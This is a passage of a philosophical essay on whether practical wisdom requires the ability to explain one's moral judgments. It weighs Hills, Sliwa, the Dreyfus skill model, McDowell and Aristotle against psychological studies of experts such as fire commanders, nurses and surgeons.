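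In her example, Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells her friend Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and knows why. But she has no idea what to say if someone asks her about fish, or about animals that farmers keep in better conditions.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills lists six abilities that make up the difference. Let *p* be a moral truth, here that eating meat is wrong, and let *q* be the reason why it is true, here that farming is cruel. Let *p′* and *q′* be a similar truth and a similar reason. Someone who understands why *p* can:

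1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
4. draw the conclusion that *p′*, or that probably *p′*, from the information that *q′*;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when she has the information that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when she has the information that *p′*.

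Hills thinks each of these six abilities is necessary and suspects that together they are enough, provided *p* is true and *q* really is the reason. In her later statement, the person must also judge that *q* is why *p*, but need only be able to do the six things "in the right sort of circumstances". Being too tired or upset to explain oneself does not count as a lack of understanding.

Of the six abilities, the second, fifth and sixth are abilities to give explanations, which suggests a short argument for the articulacy requirement. Practical wisdom includes moral understanding, and moral understanding includes the ability to explain why actions are right or wrong, so practical wisdom includes that ability. This argument goes a little beyond Hills, who writes mainly about virtue and about trusting other people's moral judgments. It sets a lower requirement than Annas did in the 1990s, since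 someone can explain a case and similar cases without a theory that unifies all of ethics.

The argument is valid, but its premises show at most that wise people have a general capacity to explain their decisions. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it. Someone who can see colours may fail to see the colour of a coat in the dark. Likewise, someone with a fine capacity for moral understanding may not understand why a particular decision was right. The premises therefore allow that a wise person may make a wise decision they cannot explain.

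### Does wisdom include understanding?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), philosophers disagree about whether wisdom is mainly a matter of justified belief, knowledge or understanding. Sharon Ryan prefers justified belief. Knowledge has to be true, and much of what people once took for knowledge has turned out to be false, so requiring knowledge might mean that Socrates and Confucius were not wise. Understanding in Hills's sense also has to be true, so requiring it raises the same problem. This problem does not rule out the requirement, because Socrates could have been wrong about a great deal and still understood why it is wrong to humiliate a friend.

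The main reason to think that wisdom includes understanding is that nobody becomes wise by memorising a wise person's conclusions. Hills makes a similar point about virtue with Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the right change. One does it from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right. She says that a virtuous person is directly sensitive to those reasons. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes her as saying that such a person is "her own moral compass" and does not merely have access to one.

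All these examples contrast understanding with borrowed judgment, such as the third shopkeeper's and Eleanor's. But people who can judge new cases for themselves have not borrowed their judgments, even if they cannot explain them. Hills faults Eleanor for being unable to draw the relevant distinctions or reach correct conclusions about similar cases. Those are failures to judge, covered by the third and fourth abilities. Eleanor presumably could not give good explanations either, so her example does not show whether wisdom requires the ability to judge or the ability to explain. The compass is an awkward image for a defender of articulacy, because people value a compass for pointing north, which it does without explanation.

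Someone could drop the premise about understanding and argue from advice instead. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people in many cultures go to the wise for advice, and that a person who makes good decisions may not be equipped to explain to others what they should do. This challenges the view that wisdom is only a skill of deciding well. Tsai replies that his two-level account can explain why wise people tend to give good advice, because it includes an intellectual skill. But people can give good advice without giving good reasons for it. "Don't tell him today" may be all the advice a worried parent needs. An adviser who can explain the advice will be more useful to her if she doubts the adviser or has to adapt the advice later, but it is less clear that such an adviser would be wiser.

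### Does understanding include explaining?

Sliwa rejects the second premise. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that people can gain it through perception, their own experience and even what others tell them. On her view, people can understand why sexual harassment is wrong even when they cannot articulate what they understand.

Much of Sliwa's argument with Hills is about whether understanding is more than knowledge. Hills describes a school that has received a batch of wildly inaccurate history books. By luck, you get the only accurate copy, read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks that you do not know why he was evil, since you could easily have had one of the bad books, but that you do understand why, since you reasoned well from a true belief. Sliwa replies that using a capacity properly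 and arriving at a truth is not always enough. In her example, someone looks at an apple-shaped box with an apple hidden inside and believes that there is an apple in front of her. She has used her eyes and her belief is true, but she has not seen an apple.

Sliwa also points out that it is strange to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil." Hills thinks that this is merely an unusual thing to say. But unusual sentences need not sound odd, as Sliwa shows with one about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles. The Stalin sentence sounds like a contradiction, unlike "I ate some of the cookies. In fact, I ate all of them", where the speaker takes back something she had only implied.

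Sliwa seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it does not settle whether understanding requires articulacy. She says herself that the two questions are independent. A philosopher could agree that understanding is a kind of knowledge and still hold that people get it by using a capacity to reason, which includes giving explanations. Sliwa separately objects that this view leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been harassed may come to understand what is wrong with harassment in a way that moral reasoning had not taught her.

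Hills could answer that such a person probably can explain it in her own words, and so has the second ability. She might say, "He talked to me as if I'd come to work for his benefit." She cites no principle, but her listener learns a good deal about what was wrong. If remarks like this count as explanations, Sliwa will find it harder to give an example of someone who understands but cannot explain. Counting them makes the second premise safer, but it also makes the requirement much easier to meet.

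Sliwa must also explain the difference between Mary and Eleanor, since she denies that Mary has some further mental state that Eleanor lacks. She says that Mary simply knows more, including how farmers keep and slaughter animals and what makes this cruel. On her account, someone understands why an action is wrong if she knows enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Understanding may therefore require articulacy in some contexts. Knowing enough might well include knowing whatever a person needs to explain her judgments when the question is who should train new teachers, but it might not when the question is who should talk to the boy this morning.

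### The school secretary

Joan is the secretary at the teacher's school. Pupils tell her things while they wait outside her office, and she has to decide which to pass on to the head of year. A girl says her parents are divorcing, which her form tutor already knows, and Joan keeps it to herself. A boy cheerfully mentions that an older lad he met at the bus station keeps buying him trainers, and Joan reports it that afternoon. Then the school gives the pupils email accounts, and a girl writes after midnight, for the third time in a week, to ask about a scarf she collected on Monday. Joan has never dealt with anything like this, but she reports it at once. Suppose she is right each time, as she has been for years.

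When the head of year asks how she decides what to pass on, she says, "I pass on the serious ones." This is a bad explanation, because she kept quiet about the divorce, which was serious, and passed on an email about a scarf, which is hardly serious in itself. If he objects, she says that the scarf was serious too, which explains nothing. A better explanation would be that she reports signs that a child may be in trouble when no adult who could help knows about it.

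Joan has the third and fourth of Hills's abilities, because she reaches the right conclusion from the facts that support it, even in a new kind of case. She lacks the second, fifth and sixth. Whether she has the first depends on how she responds to other people's explanations. Suppose the head of year suggests that she reports children who are lying, and she says that isn't it. He then suggests that she reports the ones who need an adult and haven't got one, and she says that is exactly it. By the end of the conversation she can explain her decisions in her own words. If talking to a patient colleague counts as the right sort of circumstances, Joan understood her decisions all along, and the requirement is only that she be able to find the explanation with help. If it does not count, she gained understanding during the conversation, although she still sorts the cases as she did before.

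Joan is a harder case for Sliwa than someone who cannot say why harassment is wrong. That person may have no false beliefs about the reason, whereas Joan sincerely believes a false account of why her decisions are right. Sliwa could reply that Joan's decisions show she knows the real reason, even though she also has a mistaken theory. Native English speakers are similar. They say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but many would state the wrong rule if asked. Yet we would normally say that they speak English perfectly but do not understand why the first order is correct.

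If Joan is like these speakers, Hills is right that understanding why takes more than reliable judgment. But it is then much less obvious that wisdom includes understanding why, since the pupils outside Joan's office are as safe with her as with someone who could explain everything. The short argument works only if a single sense of "understanding" makes both premises true. If understanding means responding correctly to what matters, wise people surely have it, but so does Joan. If it means being able to say what matters, Joan lacks it, but the claim that she is therefore not wise is what the argument was supposed to prove.

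Hills takes an example of the opposite problem from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women explain why a subtle remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he cannot then apply the term to new cases. Jones thinks he should trust the women's judgement even when he cannot see their reasons. A school that had to put either Peter or Joan in the office would choose Joan, because she sorts cases very well even though she explains them badly.

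Joan's bad explanation could still do harm. If she is unsure of herself one day, she might apply her own rule and decide that a pair of trainers is not serious enough to mention. When she retires, she will also pass the rule on to her successor, who will report divorces but overlook details like the trainers.

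## The case that expert judgment goes beyond words

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an industrial engineer, think that people rely on rules while learning a skill and stop relying on them as they get better. On their view, asking an expert for the rules behind her judgment is asking for something she no longer uses, so it isn't surprising that the school secretary gave a bad explanation.

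### A driver learns to slow down

The Dreyfus brothers divided skill learning into five stages in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report on research funded by the US Air Force. Their *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991) describes the stages again, using a driver and a chess player as examples.

The driver begins as a novice. Her instructor gives her rules based on features she can recognise without experience, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. The rules leave out everything else, so she stalls when she follows them on a hill in a loaded car.

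As an advanced beginner, she starts to notice things that no dial shows. Her instructor can now give her what the brothers call a maxim: change up when the engine sounds like it's racing, and down when it sounds like it's straining. The maxim would mean little to someone who had never heard those sounds, and the brothers think a few good examples teach the sounds better than any description.

A learner soon has too much to attend to. The competent driver copes by choosing a goal and considering only what matters to it. Leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, she takes into account her speed, the road surface and how rushed she is, and decides that she is going too fast. She then has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator, take her foot off it or brake. Nobody has given her a rule for choosing what to focus on, and she is emotionally involved in the result, relieved if she gets round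 the bend and shaken if she starts to skid.

The brothers think she improves further because of these feelings. After many such bends, the proficient driver senses on a rainy day, with some fear, that she is going too fast, without having to work it out. She still has to think about what to do, and considers the visibility and the angle of the road.

When the expert reaches the same bend, her foot comes off the accelerator without her comparing alternatives or even noticing what she is doing. She has learned to respond to each kind of bend with the action that suits it. The brothers say of the expert in normal conditions: "He does not reason. He does not even act deliberately." They also quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later.

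Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard as beeps, about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. This is good evidence that a master can play well without consciously working through the alternatives, although it would be stronger if the brothers had also reported how he did against the same opponent without the adding. They did not test whether he could explain his moves afterwards.

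An expert driver might well be able to explain why she slowed down. If a passenger asks, she can say, "It's wet, and that bend gets tighter." She used to consider such things deliberately, and she may remember that they matter even though she no longer thinks about them on the road. But Hubert Dreyfus, quoted by Stichter in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, says that the practically wise person, "like any expert, cannot explain why he did what he did", since no rule dictates that his action was correct. Yet people often explain what they did without citing such a rule, as the driver does. Stichter more cautiously says that experts may be able to give some explanation, though it may be inaccurate, and that they are experts either way.

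A better argument for Dreyfus's conclusion is that experts draw finer distinctions than learners do, so the words they learned as beginners may be too coarse. The driver slows down for this wet bend but not for the next one, which is also wet and gets tighter. Her answer to the passenger is true, but it leaves out whatever made her treat the two bends differently. She may have no words for that, because her instructor never taught her any and she has never needed them.

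### From driving to ethics

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that if the model is right, and if acting ethically is a form of expertise, people should learn to act ethically in much the same way as they learn to drive.

They give an example that they admit is oversimplified. A child learns the rule "never lie". A killer asks where her friend is hiding, she tells him the truth, and the friend dies. Her guilt teaches her that the rule has exceptions, and she adopts a maxim such as "never lie except when someone might be seriously hurt by telling the truth". In time, she will regret following the maxim too. With enough experience, she will tell the truth or lie as the situation requires, without appealing to rules or maxims.

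According to the brothers, to get that far she needs a talent for seeing situations as similar when experts treat them as similar, and a tendency to feel satisfaction and regret at the right times. A driver who enjoyed skidding would never learn to drive properly on ordinary roads, though she might become a good stunt driver.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus use their model of skill acquisition to take sides in a dispute among psychologists. Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people by how they reasoned about moral problems, placing those who applied universal principles highest. In his best-known problem, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, and people are asked whether he should steal it. The highest scorers tended to say that he should, because the right to life matters more than the right to property. Carol Gilligan objected that this scoring undervalued people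 like Amy, one of her interviewees, who wanted to know how the husband, the wife and the druggist could go on dealing with one another. On the Dreyfus model, someone who steps back from a situation to apply principles resembles the competent driver at the third stage, while someone who stays involved and responds to the particular people may be an expert.

Gilligan found that many of the women she interviewed could not explain the rationale for their moral responses. When she asked intuitive people what their principles were, they said things like "I try to make the world a better place." Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus think we should expect such answers from experts, who in their view have no principles to report. But people who had never thought about the matter might give the same answers, so the answers are not evidence of expertise. Amy, one of Gilligan's interviewees, was also only eleven,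 which is young for someone who is supposed to have left rules behind after long experience.

The brothers deny only that people need principles to act well in familiar situations, however complex. They accept that experts may have to fall back on principles in a situation unlike any they have met, although the resulting decisions will be crude. They also say that we must appeal to universal principles to justify what we do as right.

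### The psychiatric nurse

Stichter uses the Dreyfus model against Annas. Aristotle recommended using what is apparent as evidence about what is obscure, and Stichter infers that comparing virtue with skill helps only if we describe skills accurately. On Annas's description, many people whose peers accept them as experts would not be experts, because they can neither explain their decisions well nor state principles that unify their field. Stichter concludes that she misdescribes skills, and cites psychologists' studies of experts in support. He thinks virtue mainly consists in acting well, not explaining, so he accepts the view Annas wanted to avoid, that virtue is a sensitivity nobody can fully generalise.

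His main example comes from Patricia Benner, who applied the Dreyfus model to nursing. Benner interviewed a psychiatric nurse with more than fifteen years' experience, whose clinical judgment both nurses and doctors respected. The nurse said that when she tells a doctor a patient is psychotic, she does not always know how to "legitimize that statement", but that she is never wrong. The nurse was arranging training in language for the staff, to help her find words in professional jargon for something she did not think was "particularly describable".

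Annas faces a real difficulty because people who work in the field do not use the word "expert" as she does. The nurse's colleagues treat her as an expert although she often cannot justify her judgments to them.

Her testimony is much weaker evidence that she is as reliable as she believes. Everyone is sometimes wrong about psychosis, and Stichter says only that she is reliably correct, though probably not always. Her reputation may also partly reflect her confidence. If the doctors usually accept her word and write "psychotic" in the notes, the notes will match her judgment whether or not she is right. A better test would compare her judgments with those of doctors who had not heard them.

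The interview also does not establish how much the nurse can explain. She says that she does not *always* know how to justify her judgment, so presumably she sometimes does, and she is talking about what would satisfy a doctor. She might be able to tell another nurse, "He kept stopping to listen, and nobody was talking." That would identify a feature of the patient and suggest why it mattered, even if it would not persuade the doctor. In any case, recognising that someone is psychotic is not practical wisdom. The nurse may see at once that a man is ill but still have to think hard about whether to telephone his brother, and she may be able to explain that decision well.

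Stichter objects that Annas considers only the skills that suit her, but his own argument also faces a version of this objection. Some experts can explain their work in detail, such as an engineer who shows by calculation that a bridge will carry its load. If there are experts of both kinds, Stichter too needs a reason to think that wise people are more like the nurse than the engineer. His reason is that virtue is mainly a matter of acting well. Annas would dispute that, and studying nurses will not settle the disagreement.

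### Aristotle on experience and reasons

Both sides want Aristotle's support. Annas thinks Aristotle rejected the idea that virtue is a skill. Stichter replies that he rejected only Plato's account of skill, and agreed with Isocrates that people become skilled through experience. Stichter points out that for Aristotle we become builders by building, and become just by acting justly. Aristotle also says that general statements about how to act can only be rough, since people have to consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

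Other passages support Stichter on this point. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make somebody healthy than a man who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. He adds that young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise, because they lack experience of particular cases. He later advises us to attend to the "undemonstrated sayings and opinions" of experienced, older or practically wise people no less than to demonstrations, because "experience has given them an eye" and so "they see aright".

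That last remark is the best evidence in Aristotle for trusting people who judge well but do not prove what they say, though it does not clearly show that they cannot explain themselves. For Aristotle, a demonstration is a proof from first principles that could not be otherwise, and he says earlier in the work that there are no demonstrations about things that can vary, which include everything we deliberate about. Even the most articulate advice is therefore undemonstrated. A grandmother who says, "Don't lend him the money. He'll be ashamed of owing it, and he'll stop coming round," has given an excellent reason without demonstrating anything.

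In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle seems to agree with Isocrates about how people become skilled, but with Plato about what they then understand. Stichter relies on the passage about the remedy for bilious patients, in which Aristotle counts a generalisation from past cases as a matter of skill. But Aristotle then distinguishes skill from mere experience. He grants that experienced people often succeed, and do better than people who have theory without experience, but he thinks skilled people are wiser because they know why a thing is so, while the experienced know only that it is so. He adds that the ability to teach is a sign of knowledge, and that only skilled people have it. Annas's view is much the same.

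Aristotle's view of skill may not apply to wise people, because he also says that practical wisdom is "a virtue and not an art", where "art" translates the Greek word for skill. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, likewise describes him as moving away from skill as a model for virtue. But Aristotle's account of practical wisdom gives little support to the view that it can do without reasons. He calls it a "reasoned" capacity to act and says that wise people deliberate well. In his view, someone who reaches the right action through a false step in reasoning has not deliberated well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus regard Aristotle as the first to see that ethical experts act spontaneously, but they are troubled by his claim that a just person must choose just acts for their own sake. They think he is sometimes too concerned with what people had in mind when they acted.

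### Kindness without the concept

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell takes a different lesson from Aristotle, describing a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. No set of rules could replace this sensitivity, because even the most carefully written rules would clearly be wrong to follow in some cases. In a passage that Stichter quotes, McDowell adds that a kind person need not be articulate enough to have the concept of kindness. Even if she has it, it need not be among her reasons for acting kindly.

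McDowell claims that a kind person need not have the concept of kindness. This counts against the demand that virtuous people explain their actions in terms of the virtues, but not against the weaker demand that they be able to give reasons. Suppose a man at a party notices that a guest who knows nobody has been looking at the same bookshelf for ten minutes, so he goes over and asks her about the books. He does not think of this as kind, and perhaps he has never had much use for the word, so McDowell's claim is surely right about him. But when his wife later asks why he went over, he can tell her that the guest didn't know anyone and was pretending to read the spines.

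McDowell also doesn't think that the man acts without concepts. He and Hubert Dreyfus had a long dispute about this, which Dreyfus began in his 2005 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. McDowell had argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that the concepts we use in thinking are already at work when we perceive things. Dreyfus thought this made skilled action too much like thinking. In his view, people absorbed in a skilled activity respond directly to what the situation draws them to do, as infants and animals can. They begin to use concepts when they step back from the activity, and this often makes them perform worse. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who could no longer reliably make easy throws to first base once he started thinking about how he threw.

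McDowell replied that concepts need not be detached from the situation in the way Dreyfus assumed. He agreed that skilled people usually act without stepping back to think. But he held that a woman who catches a frisbee still has a concept of what she is doing, namely catching this frisbee. She does not need concepts for each movement of her arm and fingers. A dog may make an equally good catch without any such concept. He also thought that when people experience something they have no word for, such as an exact shade of red, they experience it in a form that would let them pick it out as "that shade" and name it.

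Dreyfus and McDowell can both accept that Knoblauch threw badly when he thought about his arm, so the example does not decide between them. McDowell would say that Knoblauch meant to throw to first base both before the trouble started and afterwards.

The dispute affects how we should regard an expert's explanations. If Dreyfus is right, an expert who describes what she responded to has to turn it into something of a different kind, and may distort it. If McDowell is right, she responded to something she could in principle pick out and name, so there is more reason to hope that she can say what struck her. But she may still fail when asked, or name the wrong feature, as the teacher might. Even if McDowell is right, that would not support Annas's older and stricter requirement, because neither he nor Dreyfus believes that wise people derive their choices from general principles.

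### Understanding that is only partly sayable

Hasselberger looks for a position between Annas and Dreyfus. He thinks skilled and virtuous people perceive situations with conceptual understanding, but that this understanding is broader than what they can put into statements. He bases this partly on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about how people discern things without reflecting.

Wittgenstein's contrast in *Philosophical Investigations* between knowing how high Mont Blanc is and knowing how a clarinet sounds helps to show how this could be so. Someone who knows the height can normally state it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may have very little to say about it, even though she can tell it from an oboe. If someone else calls one clarinet's sound "woody" and another's "glassy", she may recognize at once that he has matched each word to the right clarinet.

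Joan, the school secretary, did something similar when she rejected one of the head of year's two descriptions of her decisions and accepted the other. A thermostat also responds reliably, but it can't distinguish a good description of what it does from a bad one. If Joan's judgments involved no understanding, it would be hard to explain why one description strikes her as right and the other as wrong. This favours Hasselberger over Dreyfus. But it only partly supports Annas, because neither Joan nor the head of year may ever find words for much of what is in Joan's judgments.

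A critic might ask why the part of expert judgment that nobody can state counts as understanding and not just as a well-trained reaction. Hasselberger compares practical understanding with the appreciation of value, and music suggests how he might answer. A listener who hears a pause as hesitant in one piece might hear a pause of the same length as confident in another. Her response depends on how the pause relates to everything around it, and responding to such relations is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by understanding music. This seems a good answer, but it leaves open how much a wise person should be able to say. Hasselberger's view fits both a nurse who can explain nearly all her decisions and one who can explain hardly any.

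### Telling an expert from a confident creature of habit

Suppose the senior doctors on a hospital ward never tell patients that they are dying. A young doctor tells one, the patient weeps, his seniors disapprove, and he regrets it. He learns when to hint and when to change the subject. Ten years later, he steers every such conversation to safer topics without thinking. He has gone through something very like the five stages, but he may well have acquired only a bad habit.

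If experts need not be able to explain what they do, it is hard to see how they differ from someone who acts only from habit. Aristotle would have said that such a person lacks knowledge of causes. He compares manual workers who act from habit to fire, which burns without knowing what it does. Someone who rejects the articulacy requirement has to find another way to distinguish experts from these workers.

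Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that expert performance in ethics means doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve. They admit this is circular, but "not viciously so". In chess the circle would be harmless, since anyone can check who wins. On the ward, the accepted experts are the senior doctors, and they approve of what the young doctor does. The brothers also require a learner to feel the "socially appropriate" satisfaction or regret, but the young doctor felt the regret his seniors thought appropriate. So their account does not explain what is wrong with him.

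Expert judgment differs from habit because it depends on the facts that matter, and so changes when they change. Observers can often check this without asking for an explanation. Suppose a patient asks her doctor how long she has to live, because she needs to decide who will bring up her children. If he talks about the weather, as he does with his other patients, he is acting from habit. Joan passed a similar test with the email about the scarf. But whoever chooses the test cases needs a view about which facts matter. If nobody on the ward thinks a patient's plans for her children are relevant, nobody will count the doctor's evasion as a failure. So even if an expert can pass the test without explaining herself, the people who set it will probably have to explain to one another why they chose those cases.

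According to Stichter, people improve by trying to do what they cannot yet do, and they need feedback on how it turns out. Repeating what they can already do is not enough to make them experts. This gives us a reason to doubt the doctor, who has spent ten years avoiding the conversations he finds difficult. It also suggests that we should be readier to trust people who cannot explain themselves when they regularly see the results of what they do. The teacher saw the boy's rewritten ending, but the doctor never finds out what his patients would have done with their last weeks if they had known.

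For Birondo, real expertise goes beyond ordinary technique and includes a practical intelligence about the aim of the work. A doctor aims at health, but she has to work out what pursuing health means in each case, such as when a suffering, incurable patient who is competent to decide asks her to withdraw life support. The doctor on the ward no longer asks himself such questions. This describes his fault better than saying that he can't explain himself, although it would be hard to work out such a question, especially with colleagues, without putting some of it into words.

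The brothers take the danger of habit seriously. They quote John Dewey's warning that an expert's immediate judgments follow habits he formed without noticing. They say a wise person who suspects this of herself will retrace how she came to see the situation as she does, attending at each point to things she had not thought important. If her view does not change, she will talk to people who disagree with her. Each of them will tell a story that leads to his own view of the situation, and try to see it as the others do. They may still disagree, but they should be able to understand one another's decisions.

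This is good advice, and the doctor might well change his mind if he followed it with a nurse who had sat up at night with his patients. But he would have to be quite articulate to follow it. To bring the nurse to see a patient as he does, he has to pick out what struck him and describe it so that it strikes her too. He does not need principles to do this, and a comparison with another patient might be enough. Still, the brothers are asking more of him than they ask of the driver on the slip road. By their own account, an expert who could say nothing about how she saw a situation could not test her judgment against anyone else's.

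Being able to explain a judgment does not prove expertise. A doctor may explain fluently that bad news takes away a patient's hope, and his seniors may agree. But if he gives that reason instead of answering the questions of a mother who is trying to arrange a home for her children, his explanation only makes it harder to notice that he is acting out of habit. A colleague who answers her may be the better judge, even if all she can say afterwards is that the woman needed to know.

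## What studies of experts show about their ability to explain

Annas and the Dreyfus brothers picked their examples, the plumber and the driver, to fit their theories. Psychologists have interviewed and tested real experts for decades, and both sides of the dispute now appeal to their results. A study of firefighters has been especially influential.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how people make good decisions when they have almost no time. Working for the US Army, they interviewed 26 commanders, who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire and had 23 years' experience on average. Each commander described a difficult fire from beginning to end. The interviewer then went back over it and asked, at each point, what else the commander could have done and why they chose as they did.

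The interviews covered 156 decisions, and Klein and colleagues found any sign that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of them. In over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised a familiar kind of fire and done what was typical for that kind. The commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options. The interviewers probably didn't overlook many comparisons, because they had pressed for rules and calculations first and settled for another description only when they got none.

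From these interviews the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model. Stichter (2015), in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, describes a later form of it, which has roughly these steps:

1. The commander recognises what kind of situation this is. With that come expectations about what will happen next, suitable goals, cues to watch and a usual course of action.
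2. If nothing seems out of place, the commander acts.
3. If something does, the commander first imagines carrying out the plan.
4. If the plan fails in imagination, the commander takes the next one that comes to mind and tests it in the same way, without ranking the two.

Suppose a commander at a warehouse fire first thinks of sending a crew onto the roof to let the heat out. She pictures them there, remembers that the roof carries heavy cooling units, and thinks of going in through the loading doors instead. She has rejected the first plan without comparing it with the second. According to the *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* page on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that experience can make the first option people consider a plausible one. Stichter adds evidence that when skilled people gave up their first idea for a later one, the later one was significantly worse.

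This is evidence against the view that experts normally deliberate before they act, but Annas requires only that they can explain their actions afterwards. The commanders gave many such explanations in their interviews, which recorded their reasons for each choice.

Klein's best-known story, from his book *Sources of Power* (1998), shows how hard it can be to classify an expert as articulate or inarticulate. A lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The water had little effect. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. When Klein questioned him, he recalled that the room had been strangely quiet and hotter than a small kitchen fire would make it. That is a good explanation, though the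 lieutenant could not have given it unaided. But by then he also knew about the basement, so he and Klein may have picked out the details that fitted it.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged this kind of weakness, calling introspection an indirect measure with its own biases, valuable mainly as a source of hypotheses. Opponents of the articulacy requirement therefore cannot argue that experts' reports about their own decisions are worthless and then rely on the commanders' reports that they compared no options.

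One way to resolve this is to distinguish reports of what someone thought from reports of why the thought occurred to them. A commander who had spent ten seconds weighing one plan against another would probably remember doing so, but she may never have been aware of why the roof came to mind before the loading doors. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, whom Stichter cites, similarly thinks that people cannot report why one thought occurred to them and not another, and that they have to infer an answer or make one up.

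### What experts leave out

Psychologists who first studied expertise hoped to learn the rules experts used and teach them directly to beginners. Programmers had a similar hope for expert systems, computer programs that follow a specialist's methods. These programs also tested the specialist's description of her method. If it was complete and correct, a program that followed it should have reached her conclusions when given her cases. Ericsson reports that the programs' conclusions often matched the specialists' poorly.

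Surgeons' descriptions have similar gaps. Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons to describe from memory how to put a temporary shunt into a damaged artery in the leg. The surgeons left out nearly 70 per cent of the procedure's decisions. They would presumably have made those decisions correctly in the operating theatre, but their descriptions would have been a poor guide for a trainee. The researchers compared these descriptions with a complete one, which they got largely by interviewing another surgeon in a more structured way. So a surgeon who leaves out a decision when describing the procedure from memory may be able to supply it when asked a more specific question, such as "How do you know when to stop?"

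Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter had found the same in 1993 with 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, who could spot babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back. When interviewed patiently, the nurses described a range of signs they were using, including some not yet in the nursing literature. Benner's psychiatric nurse said that what she noticed was hardly describable. She may have been right, but a good interviewer might have helped her describe it.

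Stichter also mentions Ericsson's story about a stamp collector. A student of Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to write down everything relevant that the collector knew. They gave up after some forty hours of interviews, with no end in sight. Ericsson tells the story to show that it may be impossible to describe all of an expert's knowledge. But it is odd evidence that experts can't explain themselves, because the collector had been talking informatively for forty hours. The view that wise people can explain their choices doesn't require them to say everything they know.

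These studies are strong evidence against the idea that an expert can write out everything important in her method. They are also reason to doubt that her first answer is the whole truth. They are much weaker evidence against requiring her to say what mattered in a particular case, especially if she may have help. Stichter concludes only that experts cannot reliably explain their actions, and that psychologists therefore define expertise by performance.

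### Thinking aloud and explaining

Some verbal reports are more trustworthy than others. Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can usually say what they are thinking during a task without changing how they do it, apart from slowing down a little. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head might say "seven hundred and twenty" and then "a hundred and forty-four", because she is already thinking of those numbers. If the experimenter asks her to explain her method as she goes, she has to think about something extra, which can change what she does.

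The reports that Ericsson trusts most are therefore not explanations. As Stichter notes, they are more accurate than accounts that people give afterwards, but they aren't very detailed. This is awkward for Annas, who requires the less reliable kind. It is least awkward when the expert had a conscious thought at the time. If the teacher who held back her criticism had thought "He'll take it as proof" as the boy reached her desk, she could report that thought at lunch about as reliably as the multiplier reports her numbers. If she felt only an impulse to wait, she has no such thought to report.

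Talking about a skill can also impair it. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) had golfers putt until they reached a set standard. Some then spent five minutes describing what they had been doing, while others did an unrelated verbal task. Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting found it harder to reach the standard again than those who had not. The weaker golfers showed no such difference. In another experiment, experienced footballers dribbled more slowly when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball.

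Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, thinks people have concluded too much from such results. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she argues against the idea that experts do best when they don't think about what they are doing. Footballers don't normally monitor the sides of their feet, so the experiment made them attend to something they usually ignore. Montero holds that experts often do think while they perform, about strategy or about details they are trying to get right, and that this need not make them perform worse.

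If she is right, more passes through experts' minds than the Dreyfus brothers allow, and experts have more to report afterwards. But a dancer can concentrate intensely on the line of her arm and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. The golfers were evidently able to describe their putting for five minutes, and they putted worse because they had done so. The experiment shows that explaining a skill can impair it, but putting is not much of a guide to whether a teacher who talks about the boy over lunch will judge the next child less well that afternoon.

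### Experts who name the principle

The best evidence for Annas's older and stricter requirement comes from physics. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had taken one course, and asked them to group the problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put ramp problems together and spring problems together. The doctoral students would put a ramp problem with a spring problem if conservation of energy solved both, and they named that principle as their reason.

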